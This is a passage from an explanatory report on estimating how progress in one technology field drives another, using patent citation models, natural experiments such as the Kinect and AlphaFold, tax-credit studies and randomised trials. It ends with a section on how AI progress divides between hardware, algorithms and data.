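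Their study is still a working paper, and François Lafond, one of its authors, cites it as a preprint in a later review, *Forecasting Technological Progress*. *A new mapping of technological interdependence*, by Fronzetti Colladon and two co-authors (2023), has since tested similar ideas in a different way, using the text of patents to map the links between fields. It found that a burst of innovation in neighbouring fields had a fairly quick effect, while stronger links between fields had a slower but longer-lasting one. In the long run, the strength of the links mattered as much as how innovative the neighbours were. A study that covers only a few years could therefore miss much of the benefit of bringing two fields closer together, for example by training people in both.

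*Technology networks* (2018) looked at groups of fields connected in loops, so that each field can benefit from advances it helped bring about. At the start of the period, fields in or fed by these loops produced about twice as many patent applications as other fields. By 2011, they produced about ten times as many. We would expect this if progress in linked fields reinforces itself. But fields with many patents have more chances to form links, so growth may also have created the loops.

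### From patent counts to performance

All these tests predict the number of patents, but a field can produce many patents without improving much. Triulzi, Alstott and Magee (2020), in *Estimating technology performance improvement rates by mining patent data*, instead used patents to estimate how fast technologies improve. They studied 30 technologies with long performance records, such as how much energy a kilogram of battery can store.

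Technologies tended to improve faster when their patents cited central patents, meaning those that lie on many of the citation paths connecting earlier inventions to later ones. The centrality of the cited patents was the best predictor of improvement rates, accounting for 64% of the variation.

Singh, Triulzi and Magee (2020), in *Technological improvement rate estimates for all technologies*, applied a similar method to 1,757 fields, which together contain 97% of the US patents granted from 1976 to mid-2015. They used the centrality of each field's own patents, on a scale from 0 to 1, and adjusted it for differences in the patents' age and field. Leaving out a statistical correction, their formula is:

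yearly improvement rate = e^(6.217 × centrality − 4.974)

A field with a centrality of 0.5 would improve by about 15% a year, and one with a centrality of 0.6 by about 29%. The average estimated rate across all fields was 19%, but more than 60% of fields were below 12.5%. The slowest was mechanical skin treatment, such as hair removal, at 1.9%, and the 20 fastest all involved software. The number of patents in a field explained only about 2% of the variation in these rates, which makes patent counts a poor measure of progress.

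The estimates can be far off for individual technologies. *Functional performance improvement data and patent sets for 30 technology domains* (Triulzi and Magee, 2020) shows this by listing them beside the measured rates.

| Technology | Measured yearly improvement | Estimate from patents |
|---|---|---|
| Optical telecommunication | 65% | 38% |
| Processor chips | 36% | 44% |
| Electronic computation | 33% | 102% |
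| Genome sequencing | 29% | 12% |
| Aircraft | 12% | 6% |
| Batteries | 7% | 12% |

The estimate for electronic computation is three times too high, and the one for genome sequencing is less than half the measured rate. The researchers used both technologies to fit the formula, so errors may be larger for technologies they didn't use. The highest estimate that Singh and colleagues report is 228.8% a year, for software that manages computer networks. Since the rates describe exponential curves, performance would improve almost tenfold every year. None of the 30 technologies has a measured rate above 65%, so this estimate extrapolates far beyond the data used to fit the formula.

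Even accurate improvement rates would not be enough to measure coupling. Singh and colleagues suggest that central technologies may improve faster because they receive more knowledge from other fields. But they point out that inventors elsewhere may choose to build on technologies that are already improving quickly, which would make those technologies central. The method also gives each field a single rate for the whole period, so it can show that central fields improve faster than others, but not that a field sped up after its neighbour did.

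### Predicting which fields will become linked

Forecasters also need to know whether the links between fields will last. Acemoglu and colleagues report that the citation network changes slowly. The shares of citations between fields in one decade had a correlation above 0.9 with those in the next decade, and above 0.8 with those two decades later. Forecasters can therefore use today's links for the next decade with some confidence, although the fields compared were broad and already established.

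In *Dynamic patterns of knowledge flows across technological domains*, Kim and Magee (2017) tried to predict links among 29 narrower technologies, including batteries, solar panels and genome sequencing. They divided the years from 1976 to 2013 into eight periods and called a link strong if patents in two technologies cited each other more often than expected by chance. Only 2% to 9% of the 406 possible links were strong in any one period.

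Even a strong link can involve few citations. Citations between CT and MRI scanners were more than 13 times as common as expected in the last period, yet they made up little more than 1% of the two technologies' total. In Pichler and colleagues' model, a share that small would produce a direct elasticity of new knowledge of only about 0.01.

Kim and Magee tested eight ways of using the links between technologies in one period to predict which links would be strong in the next. The most successful, the Katz method, adds up all the direct and indirect paths between two technologies, giving much less weight to longer paths. On average, 78% of the links it predicted would be strong turned out to be, and it found 68% of all strong links.

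The best version of the method gave almost no weight to indirect paths. In each period, it predicted as many strong links as there had been in the period before, and its number of correct predictions matched the number of links that had stayed strong. Copying the previous period's list would have done equally well. The method appears to have missed all 51 cases in which a link became strong, so it would be of little use for predicting when two separate fields will start to influence each other.

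Two technologies that both drew on a third did not reliably become linked to each other. For example, cameras and LED lighting both had strong links with integrated circuits in the late 1970s, so several of the methods predicted a link between cameras and LEDs. But there were no citations between them in the next period, and a strong link appeared only between 1989 and 1993.

Technologies with many links were also not especially likely to gain new ones. Kim and Magee see this as evidence against the idea that general-purpose technologies are major sources of knowledge for other fields. But about two-thirds of the citations in their data went to technologies outside their 29, so they could have missed a technology's wide spread.

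### Why a good forecast does not prove cause

Many researchers try to rule out a common cause, such as cheaper computing, by using earlier growth in one field to predict later growth in the other. But the common cause may affect one field sooner. Suppose AI's growth is always twice that year's growth in computing, while growth in neuroscience is half of the previous year's growth in computing. (All the numbers are invented.)

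| Year | Computing growth | AI growth | Neuroscience growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 20% | 10% |
| 2 | 30% | 60% | 5% |
| 3 | 20% | 40% | 15% |
| 4 | 40% | 80% | 10% |

From the second year on, neuroscience grows exactly a quarter as fast as AI did the year before. A researcher who had only the last two columns could predict neuroscience's growth perfectly from AI's and might conclude that AI drives neuroscience, although only computing does.

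The researcher could solve this by adding computing to the forecast, because AI's growth would provide no further information. This works only if the measure of computing is accurate. If the measure were based on the wrong chips or ignored the cost of electricity, AI's growth might be a better guide to how much computing neuroscientists can afford. AI would then still improve the forecast and seem to have an effect of its own. The researcher would also have to identify every other possible common cause, such as a new mathematical method or a rise in the number of trained programmers.

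Acemoglu and colleagues removed each year's average, which accounts for causes that affect all fields equally. It doesn't account for causes such as cheaper computing, which helps AI and brain imaging more than furniture. They partly addressed this by comparing narrow fields only with others in the same broad category, such as chemicals or electronics. This lowered the elasticity in one version of their test from 0.35 to 0.19. Nearly half of the apparent effect may have come from trends shared across whole categories, but the rest was still statistically significant.

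Their results also depended on including at least some computing and communications fields. These fields may have provided most of the useful knowledge in the 1990s. But a common cause, such as cheaper chips, would also have affected these fields most, so the findings may not apply to other periods or technologies.

Comparing the real citation network with a shuffled one, sometimes called a placebo network, helps rule out chance but may not rule out a common cause. Pichler and colleagues redirected each field's citations to fields chosen from the whole patent system. Real citations tend to connect similar fields, such as two branches of electronics, which may grow together because they use the same components. A shuffled link might connect electronics to fishing equipment. The real network would then predict growth better than the shuffled one even if no knowledge passed between fields. A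 stricter test would shuffle links only among similar fields, for example by replacing one branch of electronics with another.

Counting the same patents in two fields can also make the fields seem to grow together. Suppose two fields have 100 patents each, including 40 that belong to both. If the number of shared patents doubles to 80 and nothing else changes, each field grows by 40%. Shared patents also tend to create citations between the fields, which makes the fields seem closely linked. Pichler and colleagues checked for this with an older classification system that gives each patent one main class. The results were noisier, but linked fields still tended to grow together, so shared patents are unlikely to explain the whole pattern.

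Even when one field does affect another, the order of events can be misleading. If chip companies expect AI developers to buy far more chips in three years, they may expand their research now. Chip patents would then rise before AI patents, and a forecaster might conclude that better chips had caused AI's growth, when expected demand from AI had in fact driven the chip research. The backwards test can catch some of these cases, but it relies on past growth in the downstream field, which may not reflect what companies expect.

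It is also harder to measure the link between a single pair of fields, such as AI and neuroscience. Pichler and colleagues got a precise estimate of β by combining 43,651 observations of yearly growth from hundreds of fields. Their model calculates the strength of each link by multiplying β by a citation share. If neuroscientists use AI software every day but rarely cite AI patents, the model's estimate of the direct link will be almost zero, however much time the software saves. Researchers could avoid relying on citations by testing the two fields on their own, but they would have only a few decades of yearly data, and computing became cheaper throughout that time.

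## Separating cause from coincidence with sudden changes and trials

Forecasts cannot rule out every common cause, but a sudden event can provide better evidence. If a new tool appears unexpectedly and helps one group of researchers but not a similar group, any gap that then opens between them is probably due to the tool. Economists call this a natural experiment and usually analyse it with difference-in-differences, which compares how much each group changed over the same period.

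### How difference-in-differences works

Suppose a new tool reaches one field but not a similar one. (The numbers are invented.)

| | Papers before | Papers after | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Affected field | 100 | 150 | 1.5 times |
| Comparison field | 80 | 100 | 1.25 times |

Without the tool, the affected field would probably have grown as fast as the comparison field and published 125 papers. It published 150, so the estimated effect is 150 / 125 = 1.2, or 20%. Someone who looked only at the affected field would have estimated 50%.

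The estimate assumes that both fields would have grown at the same rate without the tool. Nobody can observe that, but researchers can check whether the fields grew at similar rates before the tool arrived. If the affected field had already been outgrowing the other by 5% a year, four more years at that pace would open a gap of about 22%, even if the tool had no effect. Similar earlier growth makes the assumption more plausible but doesn't prove it, because something else may have changed when the tool arrived.

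Researchers can subtract instead of dividing. The affected field gained 50 papers and the comparison field 20, which leaves an effect of 30 papers. This assumes that both fields would otherwise have added the same number of papers, which is unrealistic if one is much larger than the other.

### What happened when motion sensing became cheap

In November 2010, Microsoft launched the Kinect, a $150 accessory that let people control its Xbox game console by moving their bodies. An electronics company offered a prize for software that would connect the Kinect to other devices, and a Spanish student released a working version a week after the launch. Microsoft objected at first but soon relented. Computer scientists could now track movement in three dimensions without buying a camera for $10,000 to $20,000 or writing complicated software to interpret its images.

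Furman and Teodoridis (2020), in *Automation, Research Technology, and Researchers’ Trajectories*, treated the Kinect's launch as a natural experiment, since even Microsoft had not expected the device to become a research tool. They used papers in computer science and electrical engineering from the four years before the launch and the four years after. They studied insiders, who had already published on motion sensing, and newcomers, who first did so after the launch. They compared each group with researchers who had a similar number of papers, number of co-authors and range of topics before the launch.

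| Papers per researcher per year | Before | After | Comparison group before | Comparison group after | Estimated effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insiders | 1.182 | 1.249 | 1.214 | 1.153 | 9% |
| Newcomers | 1.068 | 1.676 | 1.086 | 1.022 | 65% |

The averages alone give effects of 11% and 67%. The estimates in the table are slightly lower because they come from a statistical model that also adjusts for the length of each researcher's career.

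The estimate for newcomers is probably too high, because Furman and Teodoridis identified them by what they published after the launch. People who publish more papers are more likely to write at least one on motion sensing. Suppose that half of all researchers publish 4 papers after the launch and half publish 12, and that 1% of papers concern motion sensing. The researchers with at least one such paper would average 9.9 papers and the rest 7.8, a gap of 27%, even if the Kinect had no effect. Leaving out the motion-sensing papers would reduce this false gap to 13%. When Furman and Teodoridis left them out, the effect fell from 65% to 36%, and part of the 36% may still come from how they chose the group. The 9% for insiders is more reliable, because they identified insiders by their earlier work.

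The Kinect also seems to have drawn new people into motion sensing. The share of authors new to the database who published on the topic in their first year rose from about 1% in 2010 to 2.5% in 2014. Their number rose from 1,502 to 2,985, while the number of new authors in other areas fell. This count doesn't have the same problem as the newcomer estimate, but Furman and Teodoridis did not compare motion sensing with another fashionable topic, which might have grown too.

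Software sorted papers into about 50 topics to show whether researchers had changed direction. Newcomers covered 43% more topics a year than expected, and insiders 5% more. Part of this increase is automatic, since people who publish more papers usually cover more topics. Individual cases show the change of direction more clearly. For example, one newcomer who had worked on sound waves began using sound and video together to detect seizures in infants.

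Florenta Teodoridis's *Understanding Team Knowledge Production* (2018) examined how the Kinect changed research teams. When motion sensing became much cheaper, teams had less need for specialists in it. Specialists from other areas joined the research, often by working with generalists, whose broader knowledge connected the fields. In *Don't underestimate the role of generalists in innovation* (2021), Teodoridis argued that companies adopting AI should likewise mix generalists with specialists.

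The price of a suitable camera fell by a factor of about 70 to 130, and insiders published 9% more papers. If that increase is spread evenly over the price cut, each 1% fall in price was associated with about 0.02% more papers, which gives a rough elasticity. The true response to price alone may be even smaller, because the Kinect also saved researchers a lot of programming. Furman and Teodoridis could not separate the two effects.

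### Comparing scientists who use AlphaFold with those who do not

Google DeepMind's AlphaFold predicts the three-dimensional shape of a protein from the sequence of its building blocks. Biologists use these shapes to work out what proteins do and to design drugs that bind to them. Finding a protein's shape by experiment can take months or years and cost $100,000 or more. A much improved version, AlphaFold 2, astonished specialists in late 2020. DeepMind released it for free in July 2021, along with a database of 365,000 predicted shapes. A year later, the database covered more than 200 million proteins.

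The simplest way to measure AlphaFold's effect is to compare scientists who use it with those who do not. *AI in Science* (Ampudia Vicente and Richardson, 2025), produced for the Innovation Growth Lab with support from Google DeepMind, makes this comparison. It counts scientists as users if citations show that their work built on AlphaFold papers, and compares them with other structural biologists whose careers had looked similar beforehand. Users submitted 45% to 49% more experimentally determined structures but published only 2.5% more papers. Papers that built on AlphaFold received about 29% more citations.

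AlphaFold may not have caused all of these differences, since early adopters might have done better anyway. Ampudia Vicente and Richardson accept that they cannot establish cause. They also found similar gains in citations for papers that built on other recent advances in structural biology. Much of the 29% may therefore come from working on something new. The rise in structures is harder to explain this way, because it was larger than the rise associated with the other advances.

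The results for medicine are also ambiguous. Clinical articles were about twice as likely to cite a paper if it was linked to AlphaFold, but scientists who used AlphaFold did not receive more clinical citations overall. They may have used it for the work that was already closest to medical use.

### Comparing proteins instead of people

*How Artificial Intelligence Shapes Science* (Hill and Stein, 2026) compares proteins rather than researchers, which avoids the problem of who chooses to use AlphaFold. When DeepMind released its predictions, about 8% of the roughly 570,000 proteins in a curated database already had a structure found by experiment. AlphaFold added little to biologists' knowledge of these "solved" proteins' shapes, but it gave them a first detailed look at many of the others.

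Hill and Stein counted the papers on each protein from 2017 to 2024, leaving out those that reported new structures. Solved proteins started with 9 to 18 times as many papers each, depending on how papers covering several proteins were counted, so Hill and Stein compared growth rates. Research on the two groups grew at similar rates before AlphaFold, but afterwards research on unsolved proteins rose by 16% to 25% on average relative to research on solved ones. By 2024 this relative increase had reached 35% to 40%. When they also counted a protein as solved if a fairly similar one had a known structure, the average effect fell to between 7% and 17%.

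This is good evidence that AlphaFold changed what biologists study, but weaker evidence that they now do more research in total. Unsolved proteins are so numerous that together they had attracted roughly as many papers as solved ones. Suppose each group would have had 100 papers without AlphaFold, and AlphaFold shifted 10 papers from solved proteins to unsolved ones. Solved proteins would then have 90 papers and unsolved ones 110, and difference-in-differences would give an effect of 22%, even though the total number of papers hadn't changed. The estimate could also be too low if AlphaFold increased research on both groups.

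Hill and Stein used citations to check whether AlphaFold caused the rise in research on unsolved proteins. In 2024, papers on unsolved proteins cited the main AlphaFold papers about 50% more often than papers on solved proteins did. But only about 2% of all the papers cited AlphaFold. If AlphaFold increased research on unsolved proteins by 35%, about a quarter of the papers on them would not exist without it. Either most of the scientists who benefited did not cite AlphaFold, which is possible because citing it is voluntary, or something else contributed to the rise.

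They also compared small unsolved proteins on either side of a size limit in AlphaFold's database, which leaves out proteins with fewer than 15 amino acids. Research on proteins with predictions grew much faster, but the 2024 estimate ranged from 2 to 200 times, too wide to show the size of the effect.

### Did AlphaFold replace experiments?

Hill and Stein found that after AlphaFold's release, biologists deposited experimental protein structures in the main public archive at about the same rate as before, although many people had expected AlphaFold to make such experiments less necessary. This before-and-after comparison has no unaffected group, so it doesn't show that AlphaFold had no effect. AlphaFold might have replaced some experiments and prompted others, or the rate might have changed without it.

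*How AI Impacts the Quest for Knowledge* (Mohnen and Gans, 2026) compares proteins by coverage, the share of a protein's structure that AlphaFold predicts with confidence, which ranges from very little to almost all. After AlphaFold's release, deposits for a protein with full coverage rose by 41% relative to one with no coverage, and further experiments on proteins that already had a structure rose by 64%. Few proteins have no coverage at all, so a comparison between the top and bottom quarters is more realistic, and it gives increases of 14% and 21%.

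These estimates depend heavily on statistical adjustments. In the raw data, deposits rose most for proteins with the least confident predictions. Mohnen and Gans attribute this partly to better electron microscopes, which helped biologists study large proteins and proteins in cell membranes, both of which AlphaFold tends to predict less well. Adjusting for such differences reversed the pattern. If the adjustments missed another important difference between the proteins, the 41% estimate could be wrong.

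Researchers disagree about whether AlphaFold led experimenters to study new proteins. Mohnen and Gans found no increase in the number of proteins whose structures were solved for the first time, and those that biologists did solve tended to be similar to ones already solved. Sun, Choi and Yin (2026), in *AI predictions and the expansion of scientific frontiers*, reached the opposite conclusion. Before AlphaFold, the share of new proteins in experimental projects had been falling by 1.2 percentage points a year. The decline then stopped, and by late 2024 the share was 4.4 percentage points above the old trend.

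Sun and colleagues assume the decline would have continued at the same pace, but it might have levelled off anyway. When Mohnen and Gans tested an imaginary release date in 2016, they found that first structures were already becoming less common among well-predicted proteins. Their estimate therefore doesn't show that AlphaFold discouraged work on new proteins.

The evidence is more consistent for scientists who use structures but do not produce them. Sun and colleagues compared papers that rely on structural information with gene papers that do not. The two groups followed similar trends until 2020. By 2025, the first group's share of papers about genes without an experimental structure was 5.2 percentage points higher, relative to the second group's, than it had been earlier. This fits Hill and Stein's finding that research moved towards unsolved proteins.

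### More papers or faster discovery?

None of these studies measured how long a biologist takes to get from a question to an answer. More papers might only mean that more scientists were working on a topic. Counting papers by protein can also count a single discovery several times. For example, AlphaFold helped the biochemist Andrea Pauli and her colleagues identify a group of sperm proteins that recognises a protein on the egg. The database links the resulting paper to eight proteins, so the paper counts eight times unless researchers divide it among the proteins, as Hill and Stein did in one version of their analysis.

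The best evidence that AlphaFold sped up work comes from one step in X-ray experiments. To turn X-ray measurements into a structure, biologists often start from the known structure of a similar protein, which is quicker than starting from scratch. Before AlphaFold, they used this shortcut about 40 percentage points less often for proteins with no similar solved protein. Afterwards they could start from a prediction instead, and Hill and Stein found that the gap shrank to less than 10 points. But the total number of new structures hardly changed. Biologists still had to make, purify and crystallize each protein before they could use the shortcut.

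Drug research has not shown a clear benefit yet. Hill and Stein counted laboratory tests of whether candidate drugs affect a protein, and found no increase for unsolved proteins relative to solved ones. The estimate is imprecise, because only 1% of the proteins had any recorded tests and drug companies keep many of their tests private. Companies usually need evidence that a protein plays a part in a disease before they invest in such tests. Research on links between unsolved proteins and disease rose sharply in 2024, so more drug tests may follow. New medicines would still need clinical trials, which AlphaFold does not shorten.

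We cannot calculate an elasticity with respect to AI progress as a whole from these effects, because they measure what happened when one AI system solved one problem. AI could advance just as far in other ways without helping biologists.

### Using tax changes to separate spillovers from competition

Unexpected inventions are rare, so economists also use changes in policy. *Identifying Technology Spillovers and Product Market Rivalry* (Nicholas Bloom, Mark Schankerman and John Van Reenen, 2013) uses research tax credits to study how one company's research affects others. The research can help companies that work on similar technology, because they learn from it, but it can also hurt companies that sell similar products, because they lose customers.

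To separate these effects, which can cancel out, Bloom and colleagues measured how close companies were in technology and, separately, how close they were in the products they sold. They based closeness in technology on the fields in which two companies held patents:

closeness = (a₁b₁ + a₂b₂ + …) ÷ √[(a₁² + a₂² + …) × (b₁² + b₂² + …)]

Here a₁ is the share of the first company's patents in field 1, b₁ is the second company's share in that field, and so on. The score is 0 if the companies have no fields in common and 1 if their patents are divided among fields in the same way. Suppose a phone maker has 80% of its patents in chips and 20% in software, while a maker of medical scanners has 60% in chips and 40% in software. Their closeness in technology is 0.56 / 0.595, or about 0.94. They sell different products, so their closeness in the market is zero. If the phone maker does more research,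 the scanner company can learn from it without losing customers. A rival phone maker with very different patents would learn little from the research and could lose customers.

Similar companies may still increase their research together because they all see the same opportunity. Tax credits help separate this from the effect of one company's research on another. The US government and individual states changed their credits at different times, and the saving depended on where a company did its research. Bloom and colleagues estimated how much of each company's research was due to these tax differences, then tested whether that part affected other companies. They found both spillovers and losses to competition, but the spillovers were larger, so society gained more from research than the companies that paid for it.

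The method works best if the tax changes have no other effect on neighbouring companies. That might not hold, for example, if a state offered credits because its technology industry was already growing. The method also gives an average across many technologies, so a researcher estimating the link between AI and neuroscience would need a tax change or grant that affected one much more than the other.

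### Why chip export controls are hard to use as an experiment

In October 2022, the United States restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China, so Chinese developers lost access to chips that American developers could still buy. A simple comparison of the two groups' progress would not give a reliable estimate of how much AI depends on hardware, even though the restriction resembles a natural experiment.

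Chinese developers could stockpile chips, buy chip models that the controls still allowed or rent computers abroad, so it is uncertain how much computing power they lost. ChatGPT appeared a month after the controls began and changed investment in AI in both China and the United States. American developers are a poor comparison group because the controls may have left more chips for them to buy. Chinese developers could also learn from American research, and the shortage of chips gave them more reason to make their software efficient, so even if their models kept pace, this would not prove that chips matter little. A researcher would need records of how much computing power each laboratory lost, and a group of similar laboratories that lost none.

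### What randomised trials of AI assistance can measure

Researchers can run a randomised trial instead of waiting for a suitable event. They decide by chance who may use AI, or on which tasks, so the people or tasks with AI should be similar on average to those without it. The usual explanation for early adopters' success, that they were better to begin with, then no longer applies.

METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, ran such a trial in 2025 with experienced open-source programmers. The programmers listed tasks they needed to do on their own projects, and METR randomly decided whether they could use AI for each one. On average they took longer with AI, although they believed it had made them faster. AI tools have improved so much since then that the trial provides little evidence about their effect on programmers today. It is still a good reason to measure working time instead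 of asking people how much time they saved.

The results also depend on who takes part. Hill and Stein report that studies of generative AI often find substantial gains in particular kinds of work, especially for less experienced workers. A trial with beginners could therefore overstate how much AI speeds up a field that depends mainly on its experts.

Trials also become harder to run as people come to rely on AI. Programmers may refuse to take part if they might have to work without it, or may leave out the tasks they most want its help with. The trial would then mainly cover the people and tasks that benefit least, and would underestimate AI's effect.

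### Why faster tasks may not speed up a whole field

Even if we measured perfectly how much AI speeds up a task, we would not know how much faster the field advances, because a project has many steps. Suppose a project takes 100 days and AI makes a 20-day step ten times faster. The project now takes 82 days, so a team can complete about 22% more projects. Even if AI made that step instantaneous, the gain would be only 25%. If every project then had to wait for the same overbooked laboratory, the team might not complete any more projects. Similarly, in software, AI has increased the amount of code much more than the number of releases.

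People also change what they do when a task becomes easier. A biologist who saves a month on one structure might study a harder protein, and a count of structures could miss the value of that work. Collaborations may change too. *The Role of AI in Facilitating Interdisciplinary Collaboration* (2025) found that AlphaFold's effect on how often structural biologists worked with computer scientists weakened between 2022 and 2024. The study suggests that simpler tools had made the computer scientists' help less necessary, much as the Kinect reduced the need for motion-sensing specialists. Computer scientists could then work on other problems, and a study of structural biology alone would not count what they achieved there.

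Finally, the benefits of AI can reach the people who are supposed to be working without it. Suppose two groups each start with an output of 100. AI raises one group's output to 120, and the comparison group learns enough from that group to reach 110. The trial would show an effect of only 9%, although AI raised the first group's output by 20%. Assigning AI to whole laboratories instead of individuals reduces this problem, since people share most with close colleagues, but it cannot remove it, because researchers also read papers from other laboratories.

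## Estimating how much hardware progress drives AI progress

AI researchers depend on chips but rarely cite the research behind them. A paper on a new language model may name the processors its authors used, but it is unlikely to cite the engineers who designed them. Hooker (2020) observes in *The Hardware Lottery* that machine-learning researchers "mostly ignore hardware", even though it helps determine which of their ideas succeed. Chip companies also guard their research, which leaves less of it to cite. A citation-based model, such as that of Pichler and colleagues, would therefore miss one of AI's most important links to another field.

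Researchers relate the performance of AI systems to computing power and to other inputs such as algorithms, data and people. They usually measure computing power in operations, the individual additions and multiplications that a computer performs.

### How game hardware made neural networks practical

Many ideas behind deep learning are much older than its success. Researchers invented backpropagation, the standard method of adjusting a network to reduce its errors, in 1963 and reinvented it twice. By 1989 they had combined it with convolutional networks, but deep networks took decades to become widely accepted.

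Hooker attributes much of the delay to hardware. Training a neural network mostly involves multiplying big tables of numbers. Ordinary processors handle instructions one after another and lose time moving data to and from memory. Graphics processors, developed for video games and animation, do many simple multiplications at once. Researchers began using them for neural networks in the 2000s. In 2012, a Google team used 16,000 ordinary processor cores to recognise cats. A year later, another team did the same task with two ordinary cores and four graphics processors.

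Hooker says an idea wins the "hardware lottery" when it succeeds because it suits the available hardware and software, even if other ideas are just as good. A new chip typically costs $30 million to $80 million and takes two to three years to develop, so designers concentrate on methods that already have many users, which can put newer methods at a disadvantage. Capsule networks, for example, a proposed improvement on convolutional networks, ran reasonably well on ordinary processors but very poorly on chips specialised for AI. *Beyond Moore's Law* (2025) raises the same concern about transformers. If companies keep optimising chips for them, developers may neglect alternatives such as text diffusion, which might be better in the long run.

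We cannot know whether capsule networks would have succeeded on different chips, and Hooker acknowledges that such claims are hard to test. But the history shows that the elasticity of AI progress with respect to hardware depends on the kind of hardware. For example, a chip that multiplies matrices ten times faster could transform one branch of AI but do little for another.

### How closely performance followed computing power

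Thompson, Ge and Manso (2022), in *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power*, collected records of computing power and performance for five tasks.

| Task | Improvement with ten times the computing power | Variation in performance explained by computing power |
|---|---|---|
| Chess | 242 points on the Elo rating scale | 88% |
| Go | 246 Elo points | 49% |
| Weather forecasts three to seven days ahead | Temperature error lower by about a third of a degree Fahrenheit | 73% to 94% |
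| Protein folding | 6.7 points on a 100-point accuracy scale | 87% |
| BP's offshore oil exploration | Drilling success rate higher by 43 percentage points | 85% |

A chess program needs ten times as much computing power for each additional 242 rating points. A player with a 242-point rating advantage can expect to take about 80% of the points in a match. Performance therefore improves little with each 1% increase in computing power. In weather forecasting, a 1% increase reduced errors by only 0.02% to 0.04%. Computing power still mattered a great deal because it grew quickly, by about 50% a year at the US weather agency.

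The percentages in the last column show how closely performance followed computing power, not how much of the progress computing power caused. Suppose that every five years chess programs get ten times the computing power, which adds 120 points to their ratings, and better algorithms, which add another 120. Ratings would rise by 240 points with each tenfold increase in computing power. A researcher who compared only ratings and computing power would find that computing power explained 100% of the variation in ratings, although algorithms contributed half of the improvement.

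Something like this probably happened in chess. Thompson and colleagues mention a test which found that a modern program running on a 1994 personal computer would have matched Garry Kasparov, then the world champion. IBM's Deep Blue needed a supercomputer to beat him a few years later. Such a large gain from software is hard to reconcile with attributing only 12% of the variation to everything except computing. Thompson and colleagues say computing's share implicitly includes the algorithm changes needed to use the extra power.

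Thompson and colleagues give two reasons to think that computing power caused improvement. Engineers test this directly, for example by running a weather calculation for longer and checking whether the forecast improves. Organisations have also spent hundreds of millions of dollars on faster computers, which they would be unlikely to have done if the computers did not help. Both arguments are good evidence that computing power helps, but they do not show how much of the progress it caused.

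Some of the data are also limited. Of about 200 papers on protein folding, only five contained enough information to estimate computing power. The oil result covers one company, and the researchers calculated it after removing a long-term decline caused by the easiest sites running out.

### Dividing gains between computing and algorithms

In a 2013 study, Katja Grace tried to separate the contributions of hardware and algorithms to progress in chess, Go, physics simulations and two kinds of mathematical problem. According to *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (2020), Grace found that gains from algorithms were roughly 50% to 100% as large as gains from hardware. Hardware would then account for between half and two-thirds of the combined gains. Grace considered the estimates for algorithms optimistic, partly because people pay more attention to problems on which progress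 is fast.

For modern AI, researchers usually measure algorithms by how much computing they save. They assume that:

capability = quality of algorithms × training computing

The product of training computing and algorithmic efficiency is often called effective computing. Suppose a model once needed 100 units of computing to reach a certain test score, and a newer model needs 10. Algorithms have become ten times as efficient. If developers now also train their largest models with 100 times as much computing, effective computing has grown 1,000-fold. On a logarithmic scale, algorithms account for a third of that growth and computing for two-thirds.

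*Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), by Anson Ho and colleagues, estimated that the computing needed to reach a given level of performance halved about every 8.4 months (95% confidence interval 4.5 to 14.3). This implies a 22,000-fold gain in algorithmic efficiency from 2012 to 2023. The computing used for training grew about ten-million-fold over roughly the same period, so algorithms would account for 38% of the growth in effective computing and increased computing for 62%.

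According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), computing for the largest training runs has grown about fivefold a year, and algorithms have become two to six times more efficient each year. At these rates, computing would account for between 47% and 70% of the combined growth.

But much of the growth in computing comes from companies buying more chips and using them for longer. If computing per dollar improves by about 40% a year, as it did for the graphics processors typically used in machine learning, better hardware directly provides only a fifth of the growth in training computing, or 10% to 15% of the growth in effective computing. These shares probably understate hardware's importance, because companies would have had less reason to spend so much on worse chips.

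Estimates of algorithmic progress are very uncertain. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* reviews estimates with error bars ranging from 1.1-fold to 300-fold improvement a year. The reviewer, who worked on the 2024 study, guesses tenfold, with an 80% chance that the true rate is between twofold and fiftyfold. Computing's share of the growth would be 70% at twofold and 29% at fiftyfold. The 2024 study assumed that all developers had equally good software at any given time. If some consistently had better algorithms and data, its estimate could be much too high or too low.

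Better training data may also account for much of what researchers attribute to algorithms. In *Pretraining progress is mostly data* (2026), Dwarkesh Patel and J. Han tested the effects of data and model design separately on small models. They compared the design of GPT-2, a 2019 language model, with that of the newer OLMo-2. They also compared a 2019 collection of web pages with a larger, much better filtered one from 2025. The data made more difference than the design, though Patel and Han call it naive to conclude that work on model design was unimportant.

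### Why the division fails when gains depend on scale

In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to find the inventions behind the 22,000-fold gain. They took a small modern transformer, replaced its features with older ones and measured how much more computing it needed to perform equally well. Most of the modern features each reduced the computing needed by less than a factor of two. Together, all the changes they tested, including the switch to transformers from an older design called the LSTM, reduced it by a factor of 7.9. Multiplying the separate reductions would have given a factor of 21.7, so the improvements partly overlapped.

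They then trained both designs at several sizes. The LSTM needed about 8 times as much computing as the transformer to reach an easy target and 29 times as much to reach a harder one. The transformer's advantage grew with scale, and Gundlach and colleagues extended this trend to the large training runs of 2023.

| Change | Estimated saving in computing at 2023 scale |
|---|---|
| From LSTMs to early transformers | 352 times |
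| Better balance between model size and amount of training data | 3.7 times |
| All other changes included | 2.6 times |
| Combined | About 3,360 times |

The savings in the first two rows depend on the size of the training run, and they make up 88% of the total on a logarithmic scale. For a very small run, the total saving might be only about 20-fold, which is less than the 32-fold improvement chips would bring in a decade if their computing power doubled every two years.

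When an algorithm's benefit depends on scale, there is no single correct way to divide the credit between the algorithm and added computing. In an invented example, a new algorithm has the same effect as doubling the computing in a small training run, and as multiplying it by eight in a run 100 times larger. A company that adopts the algorithm and moves from the small run to the large one increases its effective computing 800-fold. If it adopts the algorithm first, the algorithm brings a twofold gain and the added computing a 400-fold gain. If it adds the computing first, the computing brings a 100-fold gain and the algorithm an eightfold one. The company ends up with the same model either way, but the algorithm's share of the gain on a logarithmic scale is 10% in the first case and 31% in the second.

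The measured pace of algorithmic progress also depends on what researchers compare new models with. Gundlach and colleagues consider a series of increasingly large models that use a "mixture of experts", a design in which only part of the model is active at a time. These models seem to become 63% more efficient each year when compared with LSTMs, but they are always about twice as efficient as ordinary transformers, so measured progress against transformers is zero.

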